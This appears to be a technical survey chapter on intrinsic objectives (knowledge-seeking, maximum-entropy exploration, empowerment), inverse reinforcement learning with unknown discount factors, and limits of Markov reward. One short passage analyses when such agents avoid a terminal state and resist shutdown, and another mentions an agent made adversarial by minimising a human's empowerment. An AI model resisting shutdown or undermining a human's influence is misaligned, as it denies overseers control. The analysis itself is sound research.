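An agent can act without ever receiving a reward if it has something else to maximise. By contrast, Bayes-optimal and asymptotically optimal agents receive rewards from the environment, and an agent in reward-free exploration receives a reward function later. A knowledge-seeking agent maximises how much it expects to learn about its environment. Maximum-entropy exploration spreads the agent's visits as evenly as possible over the states. An agent can also maximise empowerment, which measures how much influence its actions have over its later states.

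### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher and tries only to explore its world completely. Like AIXI, it starts from a prior over possible environments. This version works only in deterministic environments, and *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) changed the quantity that the agent maximises. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes both versions, using a finite lifetime of m steps instead of a discount factor.

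Let w(ν) be the probability that the agent gives to environment ν, and let e be everything it observes up to step m under some policy. If ν(e) is the probability of e in environment ν, the agent's overall probability for e is ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e). The earlier type of agent seeks entropy and the later type seeks information:

entropy = Σ ξ(e) log₂[1/ξ(e)],

information = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂[ν(e)/ξ(e)].

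By Bayes' rule, ν(e)/ξ(e) is the factor by which observing e changes the probability of ν. Entropy exceeds information by

Σ w(ν) · (entropy of the observations in ν),

which is the randomness that would remain if the agent already knew the environment. In deterministic environments this is 0, so the two types of agent behave in the same way.

Suppose one slot-machine arm tosses a coin that the agent knows is fair. A second arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that it always pays 1. Trying the second arm once gives 0.29 bits of entropy and 0.29 bits of information, after which there is nothing left to learn about it. Each coin toss gives 1 bit of entropy but no information, because heads has a probability of 1/2 in every environment the agent considers possible. The entropy-seeking agent therefore tosses the coin forever, while the information-seeking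 agent tries the second arm.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general learning agents, includes a similar experiment in a grid with a source of random observations next to the starting cell. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent ignored it. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau compared his first agent's problem to staring at a detuned television forever.

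A random process can still interest an information-seeking agent while the agent is learning how it works. If a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the first toss gives 0.36 bits of information about that probability. No number of further tosses can raise the total above log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

In the two-room environment, an agent that knows the dynamics has nothing to learn, so all policies tie. If the agent instead thinks there is a 50% chance that it can stay in L₂ and a 95% chance that it can stay in R₂, and is certain about everything else, then testing L₂ is worth 1 bit and testing R₂ is worth 0.29 bits. The agent can enter only one room, so it goes left and never learns whether it can stay in R₂. Once it has tested L₂, all its remaining options tie. Each test takes three moves, so with a lifetime of two moves all options tie from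 the start, including going to the terminal state.

Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. When moves are irreversible, this can only apply to actions that are still available, since no agent in the left room can find out about R₂. They also show that the agent avoids inescapable traps. A trap matters to the agent only if it prevents further learning, so avoiding one does not reflect a preference for survival. With a small set of possible environments, an agent with nothing else to learn would enter a trap to find out what was inside.

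### Whether finite information removes the need for a discount

An agent cannot learn more about which environment is true than it initially doesn't know. Over any number of steps, the expected information is at most the entropy of the prior,

Σ w(ν) log₂[1/w(ν)].

If an agent's prior over possible environments has finite entropy, the total information it can expect to gain about its environment is also finite, even over an unlimited future without discounting. An agent that seeks entropy in its observations has no such bound. A fair coin gives it another bit at every step, so it needs a finite lifetime or a discount to keep the total finite.

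The bound has also been useful for agents that do receive rewards. *Entropic Regret I* describes a proof that each episode's expected regret implies a minimum information gain, and points out that the prior's entropy therefore limits the total regret.

However, maximising a finite sum of information does not determine when the agent should learn. With the two arms above, trying the uncertain arm now and trying it in a million steps both give 0.29 bits, so at every step waiting is as good as trying, as long as the agent tries eventually. An agent that always waits never learns anything, although each of its choices looks optimal. Maximising the average information per step doesn't help, since the average is 0 for every policy when the total is finite. Any discount factor below 1 makes trying now better than waiting.

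A finite lifetime sets a deadline, but the agent can still wait until the last moment. If the lifetime always ends ten steps from the present, the deadline moves back with every step and the agent can wait forever.

The bound also fails for the prior that most interests Orseau and colleagues, which gives more weight to environments with short programs. Its weights add up to at most 1, but they fall so slowly with complexity that the prior's entropy, the sum in the bound, is infinite. An undiscounted agent could then expect infinite information from every policy and have no way to choose between them. The bound therefore removes the need for a discount to keep total information finite only if the prior has finite entropy. Even then, the agent needs some other reason to learn sooner rather than later.

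### The entropy of visits

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, consider an agent that tries to make its visit distribution as uniform as possible. If d(s) is the normalised discounted proportion of visits to state s, the agent maximises

H(d) = Σ d(s) log₂[1/d(s)].

The entropy is 0 if the agent is always in one state and log₂ k if it divides its visits equally among k states. The table gives the entropy of four policies for an agent that starts in R₁.

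| Policy from R₁ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates with R₂ | 0.918 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Moves to R₂ and stays there | 1 | 0.469 | 0.081 |
| Moves with probability (1−γ)/γ per step, then stays | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Among the three deterministic policies, alternating has the highest entropy when γ is above about 0.618, the positive solution of γ² + γ = 1. At lower values, the first step has so much weight that moving to R₂ and staying there balances the agent's visits better.

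No reward function on states makes alternating strictly best, because its state visits are a weighted average of those of the other two policies. The same is true of the even split between R₁ and R₂, which has the highest possible entropy. Equal rewards at R₁ and R₂ make the even split optimal, but they also make every other policy from R₁ optimal. Maximising entropy is therefore not equivalent to maximising a fixed state reward.

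An agent can also get a high entropy without alternating, since d averages over many possible runs. At γ = 0.9, it could toss a biased coin at the start to decide whether to move to R₂ and stay there (probability 5/9) or stay in R₁ (probability 4/9). Its average visits are then exactly even. As γ approaches 1, an equal mixture of staying in R₁ and settling in R₂ has the same entropy as alternating.

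*Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023) instead seeks even coverage within a single finite run. By this measure, an agent that alternates between R₁ and R₂ for ten steps scores 1 bit, and a mixture of agents that each stay in one state scores 0. An agent that spends five steps in R₁ and then five in R₂ also scores 1 bit, so it doesn't require alternation either.

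From the start of the two-room environment at γ = 0.9, the policy with the highest entropy goes left or right with probability 0.42 each and enters the terminal state with probability 0.16. Its entropy is 2.83 bits, compared with 1.70 for the best deterministic policy. The rooms are equally attractive because the agent can divide its time evenly between the inner states of either. The terminal state is also worth visiting in some runs, even though the agent can never leave it, because it is one more state to cover.

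### Computing a maximum-entropy policy

Entropy is a concave function of the visit distribution, so a mixture of two distributions has at least the average of their entropies. It is not concave in the action probabilities, because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not generally average their visits. Hazan and colleagues therefore build a mixture of policies, using ordinary reward maximisation as a subroutine:

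1. Start with any policy and estimate how often it visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward of roughly log[1/d(s)], which is highest where the agent seldom goes. A small constant keeps the reward finite in states it never visits.
3. Compute an approximately optimal policy for this reward and add it to the mixture with a small weight.
4. Estimate the visits of the new mixture and repeat from step 2.

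In each round the planner has an ordinary state reward, but that reward changes as the mixture changes. The theoretical guarantee is loose, requiring about 1.7 million rounds for eight states and an error of 0.1 (in natural logarithms).

In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and colleagues (2026) maximise the entropy of the long-run visit distribution without repeatedly running the policy to estimate it. They use average reward instead of a discount, and the reward depends on the visit distribution itself. Their algorithm, EVE, finds the solution through iterative updates similar to value iteration. In deterministic grids, its exploration was competitive with that of methods that repeatedly run the policy.

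High entropy does not guarantee that the agent visits every state. If an agent divides its time equally among 100 states and then drops one, the entropy falls by only 0.014 bits. Hazan and colleagues mention another objective, which penalises the average of log[1/d(s)] over all states. This penalty becomes infinite if the agent never visits one of them. Ridel and Cohen use a similar logarithmic objective for reward-free exploration, where the only state with a reward could be one the agent neglected.

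### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later observations. In information theory, channel capacity measures how much information a noisy line can carry. Here the agent's actions are the input to the line and its later observations are the output.

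If Aₙ is a sequence of n actions and Sₙ is the state after them, the n-step empowerment of state s is

Eₙ(s) = max I(Aₙ; Sₙ),

where the agent starts in s and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. The mutual information I is the number of bits that the later state reveals about the actions. In a deterministic environment, Eₙ(s) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states that the agent can be in after exactly n steps.

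Empowerment doesn't count states that the agent reaches only by chance. Suppose an agent can try to reach either of two states, R₁ and R₂. If it reaches the state it chose 90% of the time and the other state 10% of the time, its one-step empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the outcome is random whatever it does, its empowerment is 0, even though it visits both states equally often.

Empowerment also depends on what an agent could do rather than on what it does. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that the action distribution that achieves the channel capacity is not the agent's policy. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes a common greedy policy, in which the agent moves to the next state with the highest empowerment.

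In the two-room environment, an agent that follows this policy with n = 1 never enters the terminal state, where its empowerment is 0. Both entrances have an empowerment of 1 bit, so the agent has no preference between the rooms. In the left room, it settles in L₁, because L₂ leads only back to L₁ and so has an empowerment of 0. In the right room, both inner states have 1 bit, so the agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

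### Why empowerment does not separate the rooms

Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for needing an arbitrary horizon n that doesn't depend on the agent's discount factor. They also give examples in which empowerment fails to reflect how much control the agent has over its future. The two rooms show the same problem. In the table, "whole path" is the capacity from the agent's actions to all ten of its next states rather than only the last.

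| State | E₁ (bits) | Eₙ for n ≥ 2 (bits) | Whole path, 10 steps (bits) | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| L₂ | 0 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.579 |
| L₁ | 1 | 1 | 7.2 | 0.588 |
| R₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.667 |

From L₁, the agent can be in either L₁ or L₂ after any number of steps, and from R₁ it can likewise be in either R₁ or R₂. Ordinary empowerment counts only these end points, so it is unaffected by the fact that the agent cannot spend two consecutive steps in L₂. POWER, the average optimal value over many reward functions, depends on rewards along the way, so this restriction lowers it in the left room.

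Counting whole paths also distinguishes the rooms. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ten-step paths from R₁, but only 144 from L₁. Turner and colleagues suggest a similar correction, using the state trajectories that stationary policies produce. With deterministic policies, this would give 1 bit for L₁ and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits for R₁. They still consider POWER more suitable for MDPs because its definition uses optimal value.

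*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the capacity from actions to the whole path and lets the agent react to what it has observed. This capacity is never lower than the capacity with fixed action sequences and a single end point. Reacting makes no difference in the two rooms, where the agent can predict every outcome, but it may matter in environments that involve chance.

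Empowerment also takes a lot of computation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) calculates it exactly for an agent that observes only part of its environment, by listing every possible sequence of actions. With 5 actions, there are 3,125 sequences of length 5 and almost 10 million of length 10. Each state needs a separate calculation, which cannot reuse results from neighbouring states as value iteration does.

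### Is an intrinsic objective an objective?

These agents seem to have an objective, even though nobody has told them which states are good. Orseau describes exploration as his agent's goal, and Hazan and colleagues call the entropy of visits an "intrinsically defined" objective. Each measure ranks policies, as a reward function and a discount factor do in an ordinary decision process. But here the designer supplies a formula, and its values come from the environment's dynamics or the agent's beliefs.

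The formulas differ in how closely they resemble a reward function. Empowerment assigns a fixed number to each state, so an agent could use it as an ordinary state reward. Information gain also adds up over time, but a state may provide new information on the first visit and none on the second, so the reward must depend on the agent's history. The entropy of visits depends on the whole visit distribution, and no fixed state reward can replace it.

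These differences affect how the agents treat shutdown. An empowerment-maximising agent avoids the terminal state because it would have no influence there. An information-seeking agent avoids it only while it has more to learn elsewhere, and an entropy-maximising agent sometimes enters it. Knowing that an agent has no external reward is therefore not enough to predict whether it will resist shutdown.

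The designer also has to make choices that the dynamics don't determine. A knowledge-seeking agent needs a prior and a lifetime or discount, and maximum-entropy exploration needs a list of states and a γ or other time scale. Empowerment needs a horizon and a choice of which parts of the state matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this last choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects what the agent seeks to control. If the sensor reports only which room the agent is in, empowerment is 0 everywhere inside both rooms. If it reports every state, ten freely accessible states in Dreamland give 3.3 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for either room, even if nobody cares about the differences between the ten states.

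Empowerment can also serve as a measurement rather than an objective. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses it to test whether a system is an agent. The test counts only action sequences that fit within an initial budget. If the empowerment calculated from these sequences is about 0, and control experiments rule out an artefact, the system's actions make no difference to the measured outcomes.

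An agent can also maximise or minimise someone else's empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* measures how much influence a human has when a robot follows a given policy. Turner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which minimising a human player's empowerment made an agent adversarial, while maximising it made the agent helpful. In both cases the designer did not have to specify what the human wanted, but did have to decide whose influence to measure and whether the agent should increase or reduce it.

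## Inferring the reward and the discount factor from behaviour

The designer of an agent with an intrinsic objective can state the objective's formula, but an observer of a person or an animal has only behaviour to go on. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a rewardless decision process and a policy that the observer assumes is optimal, or nearly so, and looks for a reward function that explains the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a quadratic cost function by observing an optimal controller.

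Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave one of the first treatments in machine learning in 2000. They assumed finitely many states, a deterministic optimal policy and a reward vector r on states. Let P be the transition matrix under the observed policy, P_a the matrix if the agent took action a everywhere, and M = (I − γP)⁻¹ the successor representation. For γ above 0, the observed policy is optimal exactly when

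(P − P_a) M r ≥ 0 for every action a.

The product Mr gives the value of each state, so the condition means that no other action leads to better next states on average.

Suppose an agent in the right room of the two-room environment always moves to R₂ and stays there. The condition reduces to r(R₂) ≥ r(R₁). Rewards of 0 for R₁ and 1 for R₂ satisfy it, and so do −100 and 7. A reward of 0 everywhere also satisfies it, but it fits every other policy too. Ng and Russell used a linear program to pick a fitting reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but the agent's behaviour doesn't show that it prefers R₂ by a wide margin.

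Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem in 2004 by matching the expert's visit distribution instead of recovering its reward. A learner with the same visits as the expert earns the same value, whatever the reward is. This is enough for imitation in the same environment at the same γ, but at another γ the visits may no longer match. Matching visits also doesn't show what the expert would do if the environment changed, which is why Cao and colleagues want to recover the reward itself.

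### Potential shaping

Many rewards besides zero fit the same behaviour. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change, known as potential shaping, leaves the optimal policies the same. When the agent enters a state it receives γ times that state's potential, and one step later it pays the full potential back. The payment comes a step later, so it is discounted by a further γ and exactly cancels the gain. All that remains is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy.

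The gain and the payment cancel only if the shaping and the agent use the same γ. Suppose the shaping was built for γ₀ and the agent discounts by γ. The total added to the value of a path is

Σ γᵗ[γ₀Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)].

Since Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ) = Φ(s₀) + γ Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁), this equals

(γ₀ − γ) Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(s₀).

Apart from the constant, the mismatch works like an extra reward of (γ₀ − γ)Φ(s)/γ for each later visit to s.

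For example, suppose an agent starts at R₀, the entrance to the right room, and its true reward is 1 at R₁ and 0 elsewhere. An observer who knows that the agent's γ is 0.9 infers a reward that also contains a potential of 3 at R₂. This potential adds 2.7 for entering R₂ and subtracts 0.3 for each step the agent stays there.

| Plan from R₀, under the inferred reward | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
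|---|---|---|
| Settle in R₁ | 9 | 1 |
| Settle in R₂ | 2.7 − 2.7 = 0 | 2.7 − 0.3 = 2.4 |

At γ = 0.9, the inferred reward gives both plans their true values. At γ = 0.5, it leads the agent to choose R₂, where the true reward is 0. A smaller mismatch between the discount factors can also reverse the choice if the potential is larger. With γ₀ = 0.9 and γ = 0.89, a potential above 89 at R₂ is enough.

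### What noisy choices add

An optimal agent's choices show which action is best but not by how much. Many methods therefore assume that the agent chooses partly at random and takes better actions more often. In Cao and colleagues' version, the agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the value of taking that action and following the agent's policy afterwards.

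They show exactly how much ambiguity remains. If the observed policy π gives every action a positive probability, the observer can choose any value function v, and exactly one reward function then fits both v and π:

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Changing v is the same as potential shaping. With 100 states, the observer can choose 100 numbers freely, and no amount of data from the same agent in the same environment will determine them.

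These free numbers don't matter as long as the environment and γ stay the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. A noisy policy therefore reveals the whole ranking of policies, which an optimal policy generally doesn't. The ranking is still correct if the observer assumes the wrong λ, because this only rescales the reward.

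Suppose λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and an agent in the right room gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in R₁. The same moves are available from R₁ and R₂, so the log-odds of choosing R₁ next are γ × 1 = 0.9, a probability of 71%. Another agent gets nothing for being in R₁ but 0.9 each time it chooses to go or stay there, and it also chooses R₁ 71% of the time. The observer cannot tell from these choices whether the agent values being in R₁ or choosing it.

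### Assuming the wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate use the extra term from mismatched shaping to prove that the observer must have γ exactly right. Otherwise, in any environment where actions affect transitions, the inferred reward may have different optimal policies from the true one. The result holds for every model of behaviour that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including models of optimal and noisily optimal agents. Even if the observer has the right γ, the inferred reward may give the wrong policy when used with a different γ.

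*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a slightly wrong γ can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected the harm to be slight. They measure the error as a distance between the inferred and true rewards, which is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. However close the assumed γ is to the true one, no bound below 0.5 on this error holds for all rewards. This matters in practice because published estimates of human discount rates vary widely.

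However, the theorem describes the worst case over all reward functions. A method that is biased toward small rewards would probably not infer a potential of 89. Suppose the observer who sees the agent choose R₁ 71% of the time assumes γ = 0.5 but allows rewards only on states. The observer then infers a reward of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 at R₁ instead of 1, which still ranks the two states correctly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, but the true reward then has to satisfy the restriction.

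Restricting rewards to states doesn't always make the reward identifiable. In the two-room environment, adding 1 to the rewards at L₁ and L₂ and subtracting 9 from the reward at L₀ changes none of the agent's choices at γ = 0.9, because an agent entering the left room loses 9 immediately and gains 9 in total later. At γ = 0.99, it gains 99 later, and the inferred reward may send it left when it should go right. According to Cao and colleagues, a noisy agent's behaviour in a deterministic environment determines a state reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can choose between them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The agent can never choose between L₀ and L₁, and no chain connects them, so they are not linked.

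An arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can also lead the observer to infer a very different reward. Skalse and Abate prove this for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. For example, an agent that chooses R₁ 50.1% of the time and one that chooses it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Both agents are nearly indifferent, so the result is less worrying than it sounds. The distance measure ignores how strongly an agent prefers one policy to another.

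### Using a second discount factor or environment

Observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors can resolve the ambiguity. At γ = 0.5, the agent that values being in R₁ has log-odds of 0.5 for choosing R₁, so it does so 62% of the time. The agent that values choosing R₁ still chooses it 71% of the time, because its reward arrives immediately.

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify a reward up to a constant from the behaviour of two noisy agents that share it but have different discount factors or dynamics. The observer has to know λ and both agents' discount factors and dynamics. The result also requires that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that amounts to potential shaping for both agents.

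The two-room environment fails this condition if only γ differs. Suppose the reward may depend on actions, and change it as follows:

- add 9 for the move from the start to L₀;
- subtract 19 at L₀;
- add 1 at L₁ and L₂.

The change adds 9 − 19γ + γ²/(1−γ) to the value of going left. This is 0 at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, so an observer cannot detect the change from either agent's behaviour, but it is about 88 at γ = 0.99. If the observer knows that rewards depend only on states, the two discount factors are enough to identify every reward up to a constant, except the one at the start, which never affects a choice because the agent never returns there.

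Even when identification is possible in principle, it can require very accurate data. In the right room, the observer finds the difference in value between R₁ and R₂ by solving two linear equations, which requires dividing by the difference between the discount factors. Errors in the estimated log-probabilities grow by a factor of up to about 4 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and up to about 190 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

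It may also be hard to find two people with the same goals and different, known discount factors. Observing one agent in two environments is often more practical. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies both options and notes that the constant can never be determined from policies alone.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the observer choose the environments. For a reward on d states, an observer who can test the agent in any environment needs only about log(d/ε) of them to identify the reward to within ε. According to Cao and colleagues, the scale of the reward remains unknown as well as the constant, because the agent's choices contain no noise against which to measure the scale. The 2016 paper treats such differences as superficial. An observer limited to certain environments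 can use a greedy algorithm that picks the ones expected to rule out the most rewards.

Observing one agent as it approaches a deadline can replace observing a second agent. If no reward follows the deadline, the agent that values being in R₁ has no reason to choose it on the last step and does so half the time, whereas the agent that values choosing R₁ still does so 71% of the time. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, give conditions under which such changes in behaviour identify a reward that stays the same over time, provided that the observer knows the final reward. In a deterministic environment, these conditions hold if the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state within d steps, and has a horizon of at least d + 1.

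### When the discount factor is unknown too

An observer can't learn anything about γ from a single policy if the reward can be anything. For every γ from 0 up to 1, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that fits the observed policy. This is still true if the reward depends only on the state. In the right room, for example, the observer learns only the product of γ and the reward at R₁, so a γ of 0.9 with a reward of 1 fits as well as a γ of 0.5 with a reward of 1.8.

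Economists have the same problem when they study repeated choices among a few options, such as whether to keep a job. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that such choices don't identify the discount factor without further assumptions. A common solution is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable changes the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate reward.

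Suppose an agent with λ = 1 chooses between a reward of 1 now and an unknown reward x ten steps away, and cannot change its mind later. It chooses x 68% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.74 and xγ¹⁰ = 1.74. This fits x = 5 at γ = 0.9, but also x = 1.9 at γ = 0.99 and x ≈ 1,800 at γ = 0.5. If the agent chooses the same reward 40% of the time when it is twenty steps away, then xγ²⁰ = 0.61. Dividing the second equation by the first gives γ¹⁰ = 0.35, so γ = 0.9 and x = 5. This calculation is valid only if the extra distance doesn't change x.

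Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord later showed that an exclusion restriction on rewards narrows γ to finitely many values, but not always to one. Similar ambiguity can arise even when the observer knows every reward. The earlier example offered a choice between a reward of 1 now and rewards of 6 after one step and −8 after two. An agent that chooses each option half the time could have a γ of either 1/4 or 1/2. Pitis also describes seemingly reasonable preferences that no fixed γ fits.

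### Agents that do not discount exponentially

People often appear to discount hyperbolically, which can make them abandon their plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) distinguishes three ways an agent that discounts this way might act. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan. A naïve agent replans at every step and doesn't foresee that it will do so again. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account.

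In one example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1+t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, the naïve agent buys it but doesn't exercise, and the sophisticated agent doesn't buy it.

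An observer who assumes exponential discounting and assigns a reward of 0 to going home can explain the naïve agent's behaviour only by assigning a reward of at least 0 to the purchase. The agent then appears not to mind paying for a membership it never uses.

An observer who correctly identifies how an agent discounts may still not learn enough about its reward to work out what it would do with a consistent, exponential discount factor γ. Skalse and Abate prove that, for every true reward, some other reward explains the behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies at γ. This holds for noisy versions of all three agents, in any environment where every episode ends and actions affect where the agent goes. The exception is when γ equals the weight of the next step relative to the current one, which is 1/2 in the gym example. Even then, the problem arises in some environments where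 episodes last longer. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the observer assumes the wrong discount function.

### False beliefs about the dynamics

An error in the assumed transition probabilities has much the same effect as an error in γ. Suppose we assume that an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Adding a reward of 100 for reaching the first and −100 for reaching the second doesn't change the action's expected reward, so under this assumption it doesn't affect behaviour. But if the true probability of the first state is 0.51, it raises the expected reward by 2. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed dynamics can cause as large an error in the inferred reward as a wrong γ can.

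The observer may know the dynamics exactly and still be misled, because the agent acts on its own beliefs. Consider again the choice between a single reward of 1 and repeated tries to enter a state that gives 1 on every later step. Each try succeeds with a probability of 0.00001. The observer sees the agent try again and again, which would be a mistake for an agent that had γ = 0.99, knew the probability and cared about nothing else. At least three explanations are possible:

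| Explanation | γ | Probability the agent believes | Reward per try | Value of trying | Value of the single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.99 |
| Long horizon | 0.999 | 0.00001 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.999 |
| Enjoys trying | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.99 |

An observer who assumes that the agent knows the dynamics and has γ = 0.99 would conclude that it enjoys trying, when it may only be overestimating its chance of success. More data of the same kind won't distinguish these explanations, but the observer could tell the agent the true probability of success. If the agent believes this and takes the single reward, the false belief was the explanation. If it keeps trying, the observer could make success impossible and tell the agent so. An agent with a long horizon would then take the single reward, while one that enjoyed trying would keep trying,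 since its tries are still worth 1.0 in total.

### Which unknowns an observer can separate

| What the observer doesn't know | Extra data or assumptions | What the observer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of an optimal agent | None | A set of rewards that includes 0 |
| Reward of a noisy agent | None | The ranking of policies, in this environment and at this γ |
| Reward of a noisy agent | A second γ or environment that differs suitably | The reward, up to a constant |
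| Reward of a noisy agent | Behaviour before a deadline, with a known final reward | The reward, up to a constant, under further conditions |
| Reward of an optimal agent | Behaviour in environments that the observer chooses | Approximately the reward, up to scale and a constant |
| Reward and γ | A change that affects only the future consequences of a choice | Finitely many values of γ, sometimes one |
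| Reward and the agent's beliefs | Behaviour after the agent learns the true dynamics | The reward, as far as the rows above allow |

Every row assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward and beliefs into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018, according to Skalse and Abate, that an observer cannot learn both this rule and the reward by looking for the simplest combination of the two that fits a single set of data. For instance, a policy that is optimal for one reward is also the policy of an agent that does the worst it can under the negative of that reward. To rule out the second explanation, the observer needs evidence or an assumption about how competent the agent is.

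## What a reward function and a discount factor can and cannot express

Unlike an observer, who has to infer a goal from behaviour, a designer starts with the goal and has to express it by adding a reward function and a discount factor to a process that has neither. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. This would imply that a designer can always express the goal this way.

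Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal and on what the reward can depend on. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. Most algorithms assume a Markov reward, so most of the research is about which goals one can express.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to carry out a task in a finite environment. Alice can describe the task in three ways:

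- as a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal from the starting state while every other policy is worse;
- as an ordering of policies, possibly with ties and gaps;
- as an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can express a wish such as reaching a goal safely within thirty steps.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. It proves that, for each kind of description, some tasks have no matching Markov reward. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses.

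A smaller example shows why. Suppose the agent alternates between two states, X and Y, whatever it does, and takes action a or b in each. Alice wants it to take the same action in both. Let V(ab) be the value, starting from X, of taking a in X and b in Y. Each value is the sum of a part that depends on the action in X and a part that depends on the action in Y, so

V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba).

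If aa and bb are both optimal, then ab and ba must be optimal too, because neither can have a higher value and the two sums are equal. This is true at every γ, so changing the discount factor doesn't help. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which the acceptable policies can have different values as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. The equation rules this out too, because aa and bb can't both have higher values than ab and ba.

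A Markov reward cannot make the best action in Y depend on what the agent did in X. If the state also recorded the agent's previous action, Alice could reward Bob for repeating it.

A reward function also can't distinguish between policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. In the two-room environment, Alice might want an agent that goes left but would have settled in R₂ if it had gone right. No reward function ranks this agent above one that also goes left but would have alternated between R₁ and R₂. This limitation seems less serious, since the two agents do the same things.

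### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies in a known environment, it works as follows:

1. Compute the visit distribution of every acceptable policy, and of every other policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Value is linear in the rewards, so requiring all acceptable policies to have the same value gives a set of linear equations.
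3. Require each neighbouring policy to be worse by at least a margin ε, which gives linear inequalities.
4. Use linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If ε can be positive, the resulting rewards express the task, and otherwise no Markov reward does.

Checking the neighbours is enough because one could change an acceptable policy into any other optimal policy one action at a time, without losing value. In the example with X and Y, the neighbours are ab and ba. Adding their two inequalities and using the equation above gives ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

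The algorithm runs in polynomial time if rewards can be any real numbers. If they can take only finitely many values, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

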